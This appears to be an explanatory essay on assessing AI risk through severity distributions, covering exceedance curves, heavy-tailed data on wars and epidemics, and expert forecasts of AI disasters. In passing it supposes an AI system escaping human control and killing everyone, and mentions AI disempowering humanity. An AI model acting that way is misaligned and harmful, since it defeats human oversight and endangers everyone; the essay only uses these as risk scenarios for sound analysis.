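# Weighing AI risks by the probability of each level of harm

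## What does it mean to weigh a risk by the probability of each level of harm?

Artificial intelligence could cause a disaster that kills fifty people, a million, or everyone alive. These outcomes differ in severity, meaning how much harm an event does if it happens, and they may also differ greatly in probability. Weighing the risk means assigning a probability to every level of harm, including no harm, and considering the whole range, which is called the severity distribution. Insurers estimate such distributions for hurricanes, and engineers do so for nuclear reactors. In debates about AI and whether governments should pause its development, people often quote a single number instead of a distribution.

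A single number can still be useful. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise a new institute, founded by fellow mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, that will employ mathematicians to work on AI safety. He writes that if they can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

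Multiplying 8.2 billion people by 0.001 gives 8.2 million expected lives saved. Gowers must mean a cut of 0.1 percentage points, say from 5% to 4.9%, because cutting a 5% risk by a thousandth of itself would save only 410,000 expected lives. His calculation therefore uses one level of harm, everyone dying, and one change in probability, and the result doesn't depend on the size of the initial risk. He mentions a 30% chance that AI kills everyone within five years as a view that some circles would not find extreme. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove one three-hundredth of that risk, but a third of a risk that started at 0.3%. Either cut would save 8.2 million expected lives, though one may be far harder to achieve than the other.

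Gowers offers this calculation as a reason to help with safety research, and it works well for that. He doesn't use it to defend a pause, and judging a pause would take more, because the calculation leaves out disasters that kill fewer than everyone and the policy's downsides. It also assumes that if extinction is averted, nothing else bad happens instead. If two billion people still die when extinction is averted, the same 0.1-percentage-point cut in extinction risk saves 6.2 million expected lives, not 8.2 million.

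### The exceedance curve and expected harm

The usual way to lay out the whole spread of possible harm comes from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, in which the nuclear-risk engineers Kaplan and Garrick (1981) reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answers form a list of scenarios, each with a probability and an amount of damage. An analyst can then sort the list by damage and add up the probabilities, starting from the worst scenario. The running total at each step is the chance of at least that much damage.

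TU Delft's engineering textbook *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* calculates the probability of each level of loss for a bridge. Failure of the support beams has a 4% probability and would cost €2 million. The next most expensive scenario, damage to the pavement, has an 8% probability and would cost €700,000. So the chance of losing at least €2 million is 4%, and the chance of losing at least €700,000 is 12%.

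That running total is the exceedance probability: the probability that harm reaches at least a given level within a stated period. If $X$ is the harm done in the period,

$$EP(x) = P(X \ge x).$$

Plotted against severity, it gives the exceedance curve, which can only fall or stay level as the harm gets larger. (Actuaries often define it with "more than" in place of "at least". For most purposes the difference is trivial, but the chance of AI killing *more than* everyone is zero, so for extinction the wording matters.)

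Expected harm boils the curve down to an average. With a list of separate outcomes, multiply each level of harm $x_i$ by its probability $p_i$ and add up:

$$E[X] = \sum_i p_i\,x_i.$$

The same quantity is also the area under the exceedance curve:

$$E[X] = \int_0^\infty EP(x)\,dx.$$

The area under the curve equals the expected number of deaths. A disaster has a thousandth death only if the toll reaches at least 1,000, so the probability of that death is the height of the curve at 1,000. Adding the probabilities of the first death, the second, and so on up to the last person alive gives the expected number of deaths. It also gives the area under the curve, since each probability is the area of a strip one death wide.

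Neither formula automatically gives the worst outcome the most weight. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), a paper from the Casualty Actuarial Society, includes a made-up table of hurricanes in which a Category 5 storm has an annual probability of 0.3% and does 15 million in damage, for an expected loss of 45,000 a year. A Category 2 storm does only 3 million in damage, but its annual probability is 3%, so it contributes 90,000, the largest share of the 278,000 total. Whether moderate harms also contribute the most to expected loss from AI depends on the probability and size of each level of harm.

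### An invented example

Suppose that over the next ten years AI has a 50% chance of killing at least 100 people, a 5% chance of killing at least 1 million, a 1% chance of killing at least 800 million, and a 0.3% chance of killing all 8.2 billion. These figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast. About a tenth of humanity is 800 million people, which is roughly where *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) begins to call a risk catastrophic, although that paper counts people affected and not only people killed.

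Those four probabilities overlap, so multiplying each by a death toll and adding the results would count extinction four times. If everyone dies, then at least 800 million people have died, and at least a million, and at least 100, so the 0.3% is already included in the 1%, the 5% and the 50%. Kaplan and Garrick asked for mutually exclusive categories so that no event appears twice. Subtracting each exceedance probability from the one for the next lower death toll gives the probabilities of those categories. For instance, the chance of a toll between 1 million and 800 million is 5% minus 1%, or 4%.

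Each band then needs a representative toll to stand for everything inside it.

| Deaths within ten years | Chance of at least the lower figure | Probability of this band | Representative toll | Expected deaths | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 (treated as no harm) | 100% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 to 1 million | 50% | 45% | 1,000 | 450 | 0.001% |
| 1 million to 800 million | 5% | 4% | 10 million | 400,000 | 1% |
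| 800 million to almost everyone | 1% | 0.7% | 2 billion | 14 million | 36% |
| Everyone | 0.3% | 0.3% | 8.2 billion | 24.6 million | 63% |
| **Total** | | **100%** | | **about 39 million** | **100%** |

Skipping the subtraction would have given about 45 million, roughly 16% too much. The area method needs no subtraction because it multiplies each exceedance probability only by the extra deaths at that level. The first 1,000 deaths have a probability of 50%, the deaths from there to 10 million 5%, those from 10 million to 2 billion 1%, and the rest 0.3%. These products also add up to 39 million.

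Survey categories with no upper limit need the same care. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an expert study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), defines its top grade of physical harm as more than 1 million deaths, so that grade includes both extinction and disasters thousands of times smaller.

The figure of 39 million deaths is an average over possible decades. No row of the table has that toll, almost nobody dies in half of those decades, and most of the average comes from decades that probably won't occur. Insurers often split such an average into how often events happen and how large the loss is when they do, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies that split to the most advanced AI systems. By the table's figures, the chance of a disaster killing at least 100 people is 50%, and the average toll given such a disaster is 78 million. Yet nine in ten of those disasters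 fall in the band with a representative toll of 1,000, so knowing how often AI disasters happen would tell you very little about expected harm. *Dark Speculation* treats being able to specify the spread of losses, given an event, as a precondition for the exercise.

The expected harm depends heavily on the toll chosen to represent each band. RiskScape's *Hazard-based probabilistic models*, a guide to hazard-modeling software from New Zealand, describes estimating the average annual loss by the trapezoid rule, which joins the known points on the curve with straight lines and measures the area underneath. Applied to the four points above, this method gives about 72 million expected deaths and lowers extinction's share of them from 63% to 34%. The straight lines spread the probability evenly across each band, so the average toll between 800 million and 8.2 billion becomes 4.5 billion, compared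 with 2 billion in the table. The same four exceedance probabilities can therefore yield nearly twice the expected harm, depending on how fast the probability falls between them. This difference matters in a heavy-tailed distribution, where very large harms keep a meaningful share of the probability.

If a policy cut the probability of extinction tenfold, from 0.3% to 0.03%, and moved the difference to "no harm", the bottom row would shrink from 24.6 million expected deaths to about 2.5 million, and the total would fall from 39 million to about 17 million. If the policy instead turned those extinctions into disasters that kill two billion people, the total would fall only to about 22 million. Preventing every disaster below 800 million deaths would be a great achievement, but it would reduce the original total by only about 400,000.

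### Magnitude without likelihood, likelihood without magnitude

Someone who argues "It could kill everyone, so stop" uses the 8.2 billion deaths in the bottom row but ignores the 0.3% probability next to it. They could make the same argument if the chance of extinction were one in a trillion, even though the expected number of deaths from extinction would then be less than a hundredth of one person. Kaplan and Garrick called a list of scenarios and consequences a hazard, and kept the word risk for a list that also includes likelihoods. In their illustration, the ocean is a hazard whether you cross it in a rowboat or on the *Queen Elizabeth*, but the risk is far greater in the rowboat. Someone who makes this argument also assumes that stopping would lower the probability of extinction, without saying by how much.

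Few serious advocates of stopping AI development argue only from how severe the harm would be. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Anyone who accepts a figure like that is arguing from probability as well as severity, and the remaining dispute is about whether the figure is right and how a halt would change it.

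The opposite mistake is to ignore a risk because it probably won't happen. In the example, there is a 95% chance that AI kills fewer than a million people in the decade and a 99.7% chance that humanity survives it, but expected deaths are still 39 million. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, notes that people who ignored a rare failure have sometimes defended themselves after the disaster by arguing that it wasn't likely enough to consider. One of her cases is BP's 2010 accident in the Gulf of Mexico, which followed several near misses. The crew hoped that because the well had not yet failed catastrophically, it would not do so on their watch. She argues that an analyst has to represent the extremes of the distribution even when their probabilities look small.

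Not everybody who doubts the extinction scenario makes this mistake. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, tells readers not to worry about the human species disappearing within five years, but also holds that AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill other people. Both put little probability in the bottom row of the table and more of the concern higher up. A claim about the shape of the distribution is the right kind to make, but it needs a number. At 0.3%, extinction outweighs everything below 800 million deaths in the example by about sixty to one, so "very unlikely" has to mean well under 0.3% before the smaller disasters outweigh it.

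*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, warns that an expected loss can be small while a severe outcome remains possible. Paté-Cornell calls the expected value "insufficient" for a decision maker who puts extra weight on the extremes. Whether extinction deserves such extra weight is an ethical question that the average can't settle, which is a good reason to keep the table next to the total.

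### What a single p(doom) leaves out

Much of the public argument uses p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or something comparably bad. The same beliefs can give different values of p(doom), depending on what counts as doom. For someone who accepts every number in the table, p(doom) is 0.3% if doom means extinction, 1% if it means the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and 5% if a million deaths are enough.

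Two people can also give the same probability of extinction and expect different amounts of harm. A second person might agree on 0.3% for extinction but think AI will otherwise do very little damage. Their expected harm is about 25 million deaths, compared with the first person's 39 million, and they would see no point in a policy aimed at disasters that leave survivors. By the first person's estimates, such a policy could save up to 14 million lives in expectation without changing an extinction-only p(doom).

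Isaac King's 2024 essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* says people use the term to mean different things, such as that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it kills us within 80 to 200 years, or that we die shortly after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). In the comments, one reader imagines two people who both think AI will very likely take control away from humanity without killing it. One counts that as doom and answers 90%, while the other counts only killing humanity and answers 5%, so they think they disagree even though they expect the same future.

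Even careful wording can group together outcomes with very different death tolls. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a survey that asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Extinction would mean 8.2 billion deaths, while disempowerment could mean none. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what outcomes could be as bad as extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers one answer by distinguishing three things humanity could permanently lose, namely the survival of the species, the capacities of civilization and people's meaningful control over their lives. A death count covers only the first. Kaplan and Garrick allowed for several kinds of damage at once, which turns the curve into a surface,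 but somebody has to decide how to weigh one kind against another to get a single total.

### Period, threshold and condition

A figure needs a time period before it can go in the table. Irving's "about 50%" has a threshold and a cause but no time period. Franzen reports an estimate that does have one: Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade at greater than 10%. The length of the period can change a figure greatly. If the chance of extinction stayed at 0.3% per decade, it would add up to about 3% over a century. Even that conversion is unreliable for AI, because the hazard rate (the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet) may rise or fall steeply as the technology changes.

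A harm threshold has to specify whether it applies to a single event or to a year's total. Actuaries use separate curves for the largest event in a year and for the year's total. If ten AI accidents in one year kill 20 people each, the total of 200 deaths passes a 100-death threshold, though no single accident does. The distinction doesn't matter for human extinction, which can happen only once.

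The condition attached to a probability is the easiest part to overlook. A 3% chance of extinction *if* somebody builds artificial general intelligence this decade, together with a 10% chance that somebody does, contributes 0.3% to the overall probability. One person can therefore quote 3% and another 0.3% while holding the same view. Conditions also cover what people do about the danger. In an online discussion, *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, one commenter objects to asking how likely doom is if companies build superintelligence soon with present techniques, because companies will be using different techniques by the time they can build it, so the answer may greatly overstate the actual risk.

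For a decision about policy, the condition that matters is the policy itself. Kaplan and Garrick described risk analysis as an attempt to envision how the future turns out under a particular course of action, or of inaction. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about two futures, one in which organizations and governments carry on as usual and one in which they adopt practical safeguards. *R-BED* writes the comparison as a subtraction,

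$$L_{\text{incr}} = L_{\text{with}} - L_{\text{baseline}},$$

where the baseline is a stated account of what would have happened otherwise, and the result can be negative. Gowers's 0.1 points is a difference of this kind at one level of severity. A pause would need one for every row of the table, and the differences need not all have the same sign.

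## Which levels of severity contribute most to expected harm?

In the invented example above, extinction accounted for 63% of expected deaths, and disasters killing between 1 million and 800 million people for 1%. For a real hazard, the split depends on how fast the exceedance probability falls as severity rises. Nobody has a long record of AI disasters from which to measure that rate, but statisticians have measured it for wars and epidemics.

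### Thin tails, heavy tails and power laws

Human height has a thin tail. Many people are 10% taller than average, hardly anyone is 50% taller, and nobody is ten times as tall. In a thin-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a value eventually falls by at least some constant factor with each extra centimeter (or death, or dollar), so extreme values soon become practically impossible. In a heavy-tailed distribution, this probability falls more slowly.

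To show how a heavy tail changes a distribution, Clauset (2019) imagines in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* that Americans' heights had one but kept their real average of about 1.7 meters. About 180 million people would be 17 centimeters tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. If you measured everyone in random order, you would see long runs of tiny people and, rarely, a giant who shifted the average of everyone measured so far.

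The heights in this example follow a power law, a common model of a heavy tail:

$$P(X \ge x) = \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad x \ge x_0.$$

Here $x_0$ is the lowest severity that the law covers and $\alpha$ is the tail exponent. Multiplying the severity by ten divides the exceedance probability by $10^\alpha$, whether you go from 100 deaths to 1,000 or from 100 million to a billion. A smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail.

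This rule determines how much each level of severity contributes to expected harm. If you move up one tenfold band, every toll is ten times larger and its probability is $10^\alpha$ times smaller, so the band's contribution changes by a factor of $10^{1-\alpha}$. The full calculation multiplies each toll $t$ by its probability density and integrates over the band from $x$ to $10x$:

$$\int_x^{10x} t\,\frac{\alpha x_0^\alpha}{t^{\alpha+1}}\,dt = \frac{\alpha\,(10^{1-\alpha}-1)}{1-\alpha}\,x_0^\alpha\,x^{1-\alpha}.$$

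Only the factor $x^{1-\alpha}$ differs from band to band. At $\alpha = 1$, where the integral becomes $x_0 \ln 10$, every band contributes the same amount, so disasters killing 1,000 to 10,000 people contribute as much expected harm as those killing 100 million to a billion. At $\alpha = 0.5$, each band contributes about 3.2 times as much as the one below it, and at $\alpha = 1.5$, about 32% as much.

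The table applies this to a disaster that has killed at least 100 people. A power law gives some probability to death tolls larger than the world's population, so the table counts every toll above 8.2 billion as the death of everyone.

| Deaths | Share of expected deaths, α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 10,000 | 90% | 24% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 to 1 million | 9% | 24% | 0.5% |
| 1 million to 100 million | 0.9% | 24% | 5% |
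| 100 million to almost everyone | 0.1% | 23% | 44% |
| Everyone | 0.004% | 5% | 50% |
| **Average deaths per disaster** | **300** | **1,900** | **1.8 million** |

Small differences in $\alpha$ greatly change the probability of the deadliest disasters. The chance that a disaster with at least 100 deaths goes on to kill 8.2 billion people is about 1 in 80 million at $\alpha = 1$ and about 1 in 9,000 at $\alpha = 0.5$. In the previous section's invented example, the chance was about 1 in 170 (0.3% divided by 50%), which a single power law would produce with an $\alpha$ of about 0.28.

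### Exponents for wars and epidemics

Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, with tolls ranging from 1,000 battle deaths to 16.6 million in the Second World War. A power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths well. The published exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07 describes the probability density, which falls one power faster than the exceedance probability, so the $\alpha$ used here is 0.53. The data therefore suggest that the largest wars cause most of the deaths, whereas mistaking 1.53 for $\alpha$ would suggest that small wars do. Clauset estimates a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any 100 years.

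Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, went back two thousand years and counted civilian as well as military deaths. Their list of 565 events includes civil wars and a few mass killings by dictatorships. They estimate $1/\alpha$ at about 1.5 for conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, which gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.67. Ancient death tolls are unreliable, so they repeated the estimate 100,000 times, each time randomly removing up to a tenth of the conflicts above the threshold. $\alpha$ stayed below 1 in over 99% of the runs.

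In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) studied 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of Covid-19. Their estimate, based on about 25 outbreaks with more than 200,000 deaths, implies an $\alpha$ of 0.62. The margin of error is wide enough that they concede more data might raise the estimate above 1.

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) compiles data on 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of them with known death tolls. It measures intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of world population, and finds an $\alpha$ of 0.71. A slow epidemic can have a low intensity and still kill many people, so this exponent isn't directly comparable with the others.

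| Record | What the researchers measured | α | Expected harm in each tenfold band, relative to the band below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars between states, 1823–2003 | Battle deaths | 0.53 | 3.0 times |
| Armed conflicts, AD 1–2015 | Deaths of soldiers and civilians | 0.67 | 2.1 times |
| Epidemics, 429 BC–2020 | Deaths | 0.62 | 2.4 times |
| Epidemics, 1600–1945 | Deaths per year as a share of world population | 0.71 | 1.9 times (for intensity) |

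All four exponents are below 1, so in these records the rarest and largest events account for most of the expected harm. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) reports that deaths in natural disasters follow power laws with exponents similar to those for wars.

Researchers disagree about whether the tails are power laws. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalyzed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fits them just as well. A log-normal tail is also heavy, but it keeps getting steeper as severity rises. In Corral's tests, the power law fit only the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths, and the fitted $\alpha$ kept rising with the cut-off, as it would if the data were log-normal.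 A longer analysis, *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), reports that in simulated log-normal data, the largest events always passed the test for a power law.

The choice of curve greatly affects the probability of extinction. Extended to 8.2 billion deaths, Corral's power law gives about a 1 in 120 chance per epidemic, and the log-normal about 1 in 3,000. The choice has less effect on which severities matter most, because even with the log-normal, each tenfold band contributes more expected deaths than the band below it, up to the population of the world.

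Researchers also dispute whether the record of past wars still applies. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) examined wars from 1816 to 2007 and estimated that the probability of a decline in raw battle deaths never rose above 0.37. After an adjustment for people's changing risk of dying in war, the probability passed 0.66 for a broad range of war sizes. Clauset warns that dividing death tolls by world population almost always produces an apparent decline, because the population has grown so much. Clauset also calculates that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last about another century before it could be distinguished from chance.

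### Why the average of past disasters misleads

Averaging the harm from past events usually underestimates expected harm when the distribution has a heavy tail, because the events that contribute most to expected harm probably haven't happened yet. You can use the average as an estimate when the tail is thin.

In the $\alpha = 0.5$ column of the first table, the true average is 1.8 million deaths per disaster. More than 99% of that average comes from disasters that kill over a million people, though each disaster has only a 1% chance of being that large. After 100 disasters, there is about an even chance that their average toll is below 35,000. One very large disaster would then raise the average sharply. In Cirillo and Taleb's list of epidemics, the Black Death accounts for about 39% of all deaths.

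They therefore calculate the average from the fitted curve, which includes death tolls larger than any on record. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the curve gives an average of 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the record. For large wars, with tolls scaled to today's population, the curve gives 36.9 million, compared with 17.7 million in the record. The accuracy of these corrections depends on the accuracy of the curve, and Corral's objection applies to them too.

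The same problem would affect any attempt to judge AI by its early record, because even a very heavy tail produces mostly quiet decades.

### Extending the curve to extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, extended such curves to human extinction by biological weapons. For terrorism with biological or chemical weapons they took an $\alpha$ of 0.5 from earlier research, which makes the probability that an attack kills more than 5 billion people

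$$(5 \times 10^9)^{-0.5} \approx 0.000014.$$

They assumed one attack a year, and that 10% of attacks this deadly would eventually lead to extinction, through the breakdown of society or other knock-on effects. This gives an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million. For wars they used an $\alpha$ of 0.41, which implies that about 1 war in 10,000 kills more than 5 billion people. They assumed that a new war starts every two years, that bioweapons are responsible for a tenth of the extreme cases, and that a tenth of those end in extinction. This gives an annual risk of 5 in 10 million.

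Both calculations start the curve at a single death, which is questionable. Only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents in the cited record killed anyone, so counting only deadly attacks would divide the terrorism estimate by about 40. The war estimate is probably too low, because Clauset's data include only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Starting the curve at 1,000 would multiply that estimate by about 17.

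Millett and Snyder-Beattie call this method naive and say their estimates could be off by many orders of magnitude. They also used an informal survey of experts and a calculation based on laboratory accidents. Across all three methods, their estimates of extinction risk per century range from 0.00016% to 2%, a factor of more than 10,000.

A single method can also produce a wide range of estimates when the record is short. If Clauset's curve continued to 8.2 billion battle deaths, a war that large would occur about once in 5,800 years. Moving $\alpha$ by the published margin of 0.07 changes that to once in 2,200 years or once in 15,500. Estimates of how often events occur add further uncertainty. Marani and colleagues wrote in their original abstract that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur about once in 400 years, but their corrected estimate is about once in 879 years.

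Then there is the limit on how many people can die. The first table dealt with it by counting everything beyond 8.2 billion deaths as extinction. Cirillo and Taleb bend the curve instead. If $L$ is the lowest toll they consider and $H$ is the world population, they convert each actual toll $y$ into a hypothetical toll that has no upper limit:

$$\varphi(y) = L - H \ln\left(\frac{H-y}{H-L}\right).$$

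Cirillo and Taleb fit the power law to the hypothetical tolls and convert the results back. Small tolls hardly change, but a hypothetical toll of 8.2 billion becomes about 5.2 billion actual deaths, and only an infinite one would mean that everyone dies. Applied to the $\alpha = 0.5$ column of the table, their method lowers the average toll only from 1.8 million to 1.6 million, but it lowers the probability that everyone dies from 1 in 9,000 to zero. We can't tell from the historical record which treatment is right, because by their figures no armed conflict has killed more than 19% of the people alive at the time.

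Extending the curve also assumes that whatever makes small disasters grow keeps working at every size. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, tested this with yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. They found that in each further year of a war, the fighting has about a 10% chance of becoming twice as deadly and a 1% chance of becoming at least ten times as deadly. But the deadliest civil wars tended to de-escalate, perhaps because recruits ran short or people tired of fighting, and very large civil wars are rarer than the power law for interstate wars would predict. Wars between states showed no such tendency, though the data included only 18 that lasted more than a year.

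Epidemics may also be limited in how many people they kill. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that to kill everyone, a disease would have to reach remote populations and overcome rare genetic resistance, and that there is often an evolutionary trade-off between how deadly a disease is and how well it spreads. Yet after Europeans brought new diseases to North America, the Western Abenaki lost 98% of their population. Someone designing a pathogen could also combine traits that rarely evolve together.

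Extinction may not belong on the curve. An attempt to kill everyone differs in more than size from an attack meant to kill ten people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons to cause human extinction, and you couldn't estimate its chance of success by counting smaller attacks. Much the same is true of scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control and kills everyone. The probability of such a scenario would be a separate lump at the end of the distribution.

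Even a small lump of probability at extinction can outweigh the rest of the curve. Suppose, as in the invented example, that AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster with at least 100 deaths, and that death tolls follow a power law with $\alpha = 0.5$. The whole curve then contributes about 0.9 million expected deaths, while a separate 0.3% chance of extinction contributes 24.6 million. That 0.3% can't be estimated from records of past disasters, so it has to come from arguments about AI itself or from people's judgments, which imply their own tail exponents.

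### Weitzman's dismal theorem

If $\alpha$ is 1 or less and nothing limits the harm, expected harm is infinite, because every tenfold band adds at least as much as the one below it. Expected deaths are still finite, because deaths can't exceed the population. Weitzman (2009) showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that expected loss can also be infinite when economists measure losses in welfare, a result known as the dismal theorem.

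The theorem starts from the value of an extra dollar to people in the future, which is higher the poorer they are. If their consumption is $C$ times today's, economists often write this value as $C^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ measures aversion to risk. With $\eta = 2$, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much if consumption falls to a tenth of today's level and 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth. The value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

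If the logarithm of consumption followed a bell curve of known width, ruin would be so improbable that the expected value of the extra dollar would stay finite. But economists have to estimate the width from limited data, and it could always be much larger than they think. Averaging over the possible widths turns the bell curve into a distribution with a power-law tail. More data make this tail thinner, but no finite amount turns the distribution back into a bell curve.

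Combining the two steps produces the infinity. If $y = \ln C$ has probability density $f(y)$, the expected value of the extra dollar is

$$E[C^{-\eta}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\eta y} f(y)\,dy.$$

As consumption falls toward zero, the value of an extra dollar grows exponentially, while the probability of the outcome shrinks only as a power. Suppose the power-law tail of $y$ has an exponent of 3. A collapse to 0.1% of today's consumption then makes the extra dollar 100 times as valuable as a collapse to 1% does, but is only about 3.4 times less likely. Deeper collapses add more and more to the integral, so it is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should pay almost any price to guarantee the future one extra dollar.

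Nordhaus (2010), another economist, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on risk aversion and the structure of uncertainty. Setting a floor below which consumption can't fall removes the infinity, as does limiting how much an extra dollar can be worth. The answer then depends on which limit the analyst chooses. In the example, lowering the floor from 1% to 0.1% of today's consumption makes the worst case count about 30 times as much, and data from ordinary times can't show which floor is right.

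Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. The philosopher Dethier argues that Weitzman and Nordhaus disagreed less about the evidence than about which possibilities people should consider when making political decisions.

The theorem also leaves out the downsides of reducing the danger. A policy can carry its own small chance of ruin, and if its losses have the same kind of tail, the expected loss is infinite whether or not governments adopt it. Comparing the two options then requires a limit on losses. The limit is 8.2 billion if only deaths among people alive today count, but far higher if the analyst also counts everyone who might have lived in later centuries. At $\alpha = 0.5$, expected harm grows with the square root of the limit, so raising the limit a millionfold makes expected harm a thousand times larger.

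## What do expert surveys and forecasting panels say about each level of severity?

A forecasting tournament in 2022 and two large expert panels in 2025 and 2026 estimated the probabilities of AI disasters of different sizes. Each group considered only a few levels of harm, and the groups used different thresholds. Together, their estimates cover disasters from an accident that kills 50 people to the death of everyone, so with some care you can sketch an exceedance curve from them.

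### At least 50 deaths

The lowest threshold comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. For the ninth survey, in May and June 2026, the institute also questioned members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives each group's median answers.

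The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens, it has a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% probability of such an event gives roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

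The threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion combines two very different levels of harm. If you value a life at $10 million, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths. A cyberattack that froze a payment network for a week might pass the threshold without killing anyone, so the median expert's probability of an event with 50 deaths is at most 62%.

### A million deaths, or something comparable

Saeri and colleagues asked about a much higher threshold and a much shorter period. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The study ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts finished all three. It covered 24 risks, but each expert rated only the ones they knew about, so each figure is based on ratings from 34 to 163 experts.

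For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause in the next five years. Few other surveys provide a severity distribution like this for each risk. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
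| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

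No severity level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot testing because some of the risks already caused more damage than that every year.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as usual. The next table lists the five risks with the highest average severity. Its last column comes from a second scenario, in which governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

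| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

These percentages are means across the experts. The intervals show how much each mean might have differed if Saeri and colleagues had drawn a different set of similar experts. They don't show how widely the experts disagreed. The experts' greatest disagreement about severity was over the probability of catastrophe.

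The study ranks the risks by average severity on a scale from 1 to 5, and the five score almost the same, from 3.44 to 3.49. That average is a poor guide to expected harm because it treats the step from severe to catastrophic as equal to the step from negligible to minor, although the first can mean hundreds of millions of extra deaths and the second a broken leg.

Mitigation cut the chance of catastrophe by roughly 40% to 60% for the first four risks in the table. All 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and five stayed above 10%, including environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the mitigations only briefly, and they acknowledge that the experts may have had different policies in mind. They also can't tell whether the biggest risks fell most because they are the easiest to reduce or because they started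 highest.

The 21.5% estimate for catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 covers more than the chance of a million deaths, because an expert could have been thinking of financial loss or of harm with no obvious price. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the same research team, lists the collapse of democratic norms or privacy among its examples of catastrophic harm. One expert said environmental harm would persist because data infrastructure and large models will keep consuming energy, which is very different from killing a million people. Saeri and colleagues themselves suspect that the severity levels aren't equivalent across kinds of harm, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

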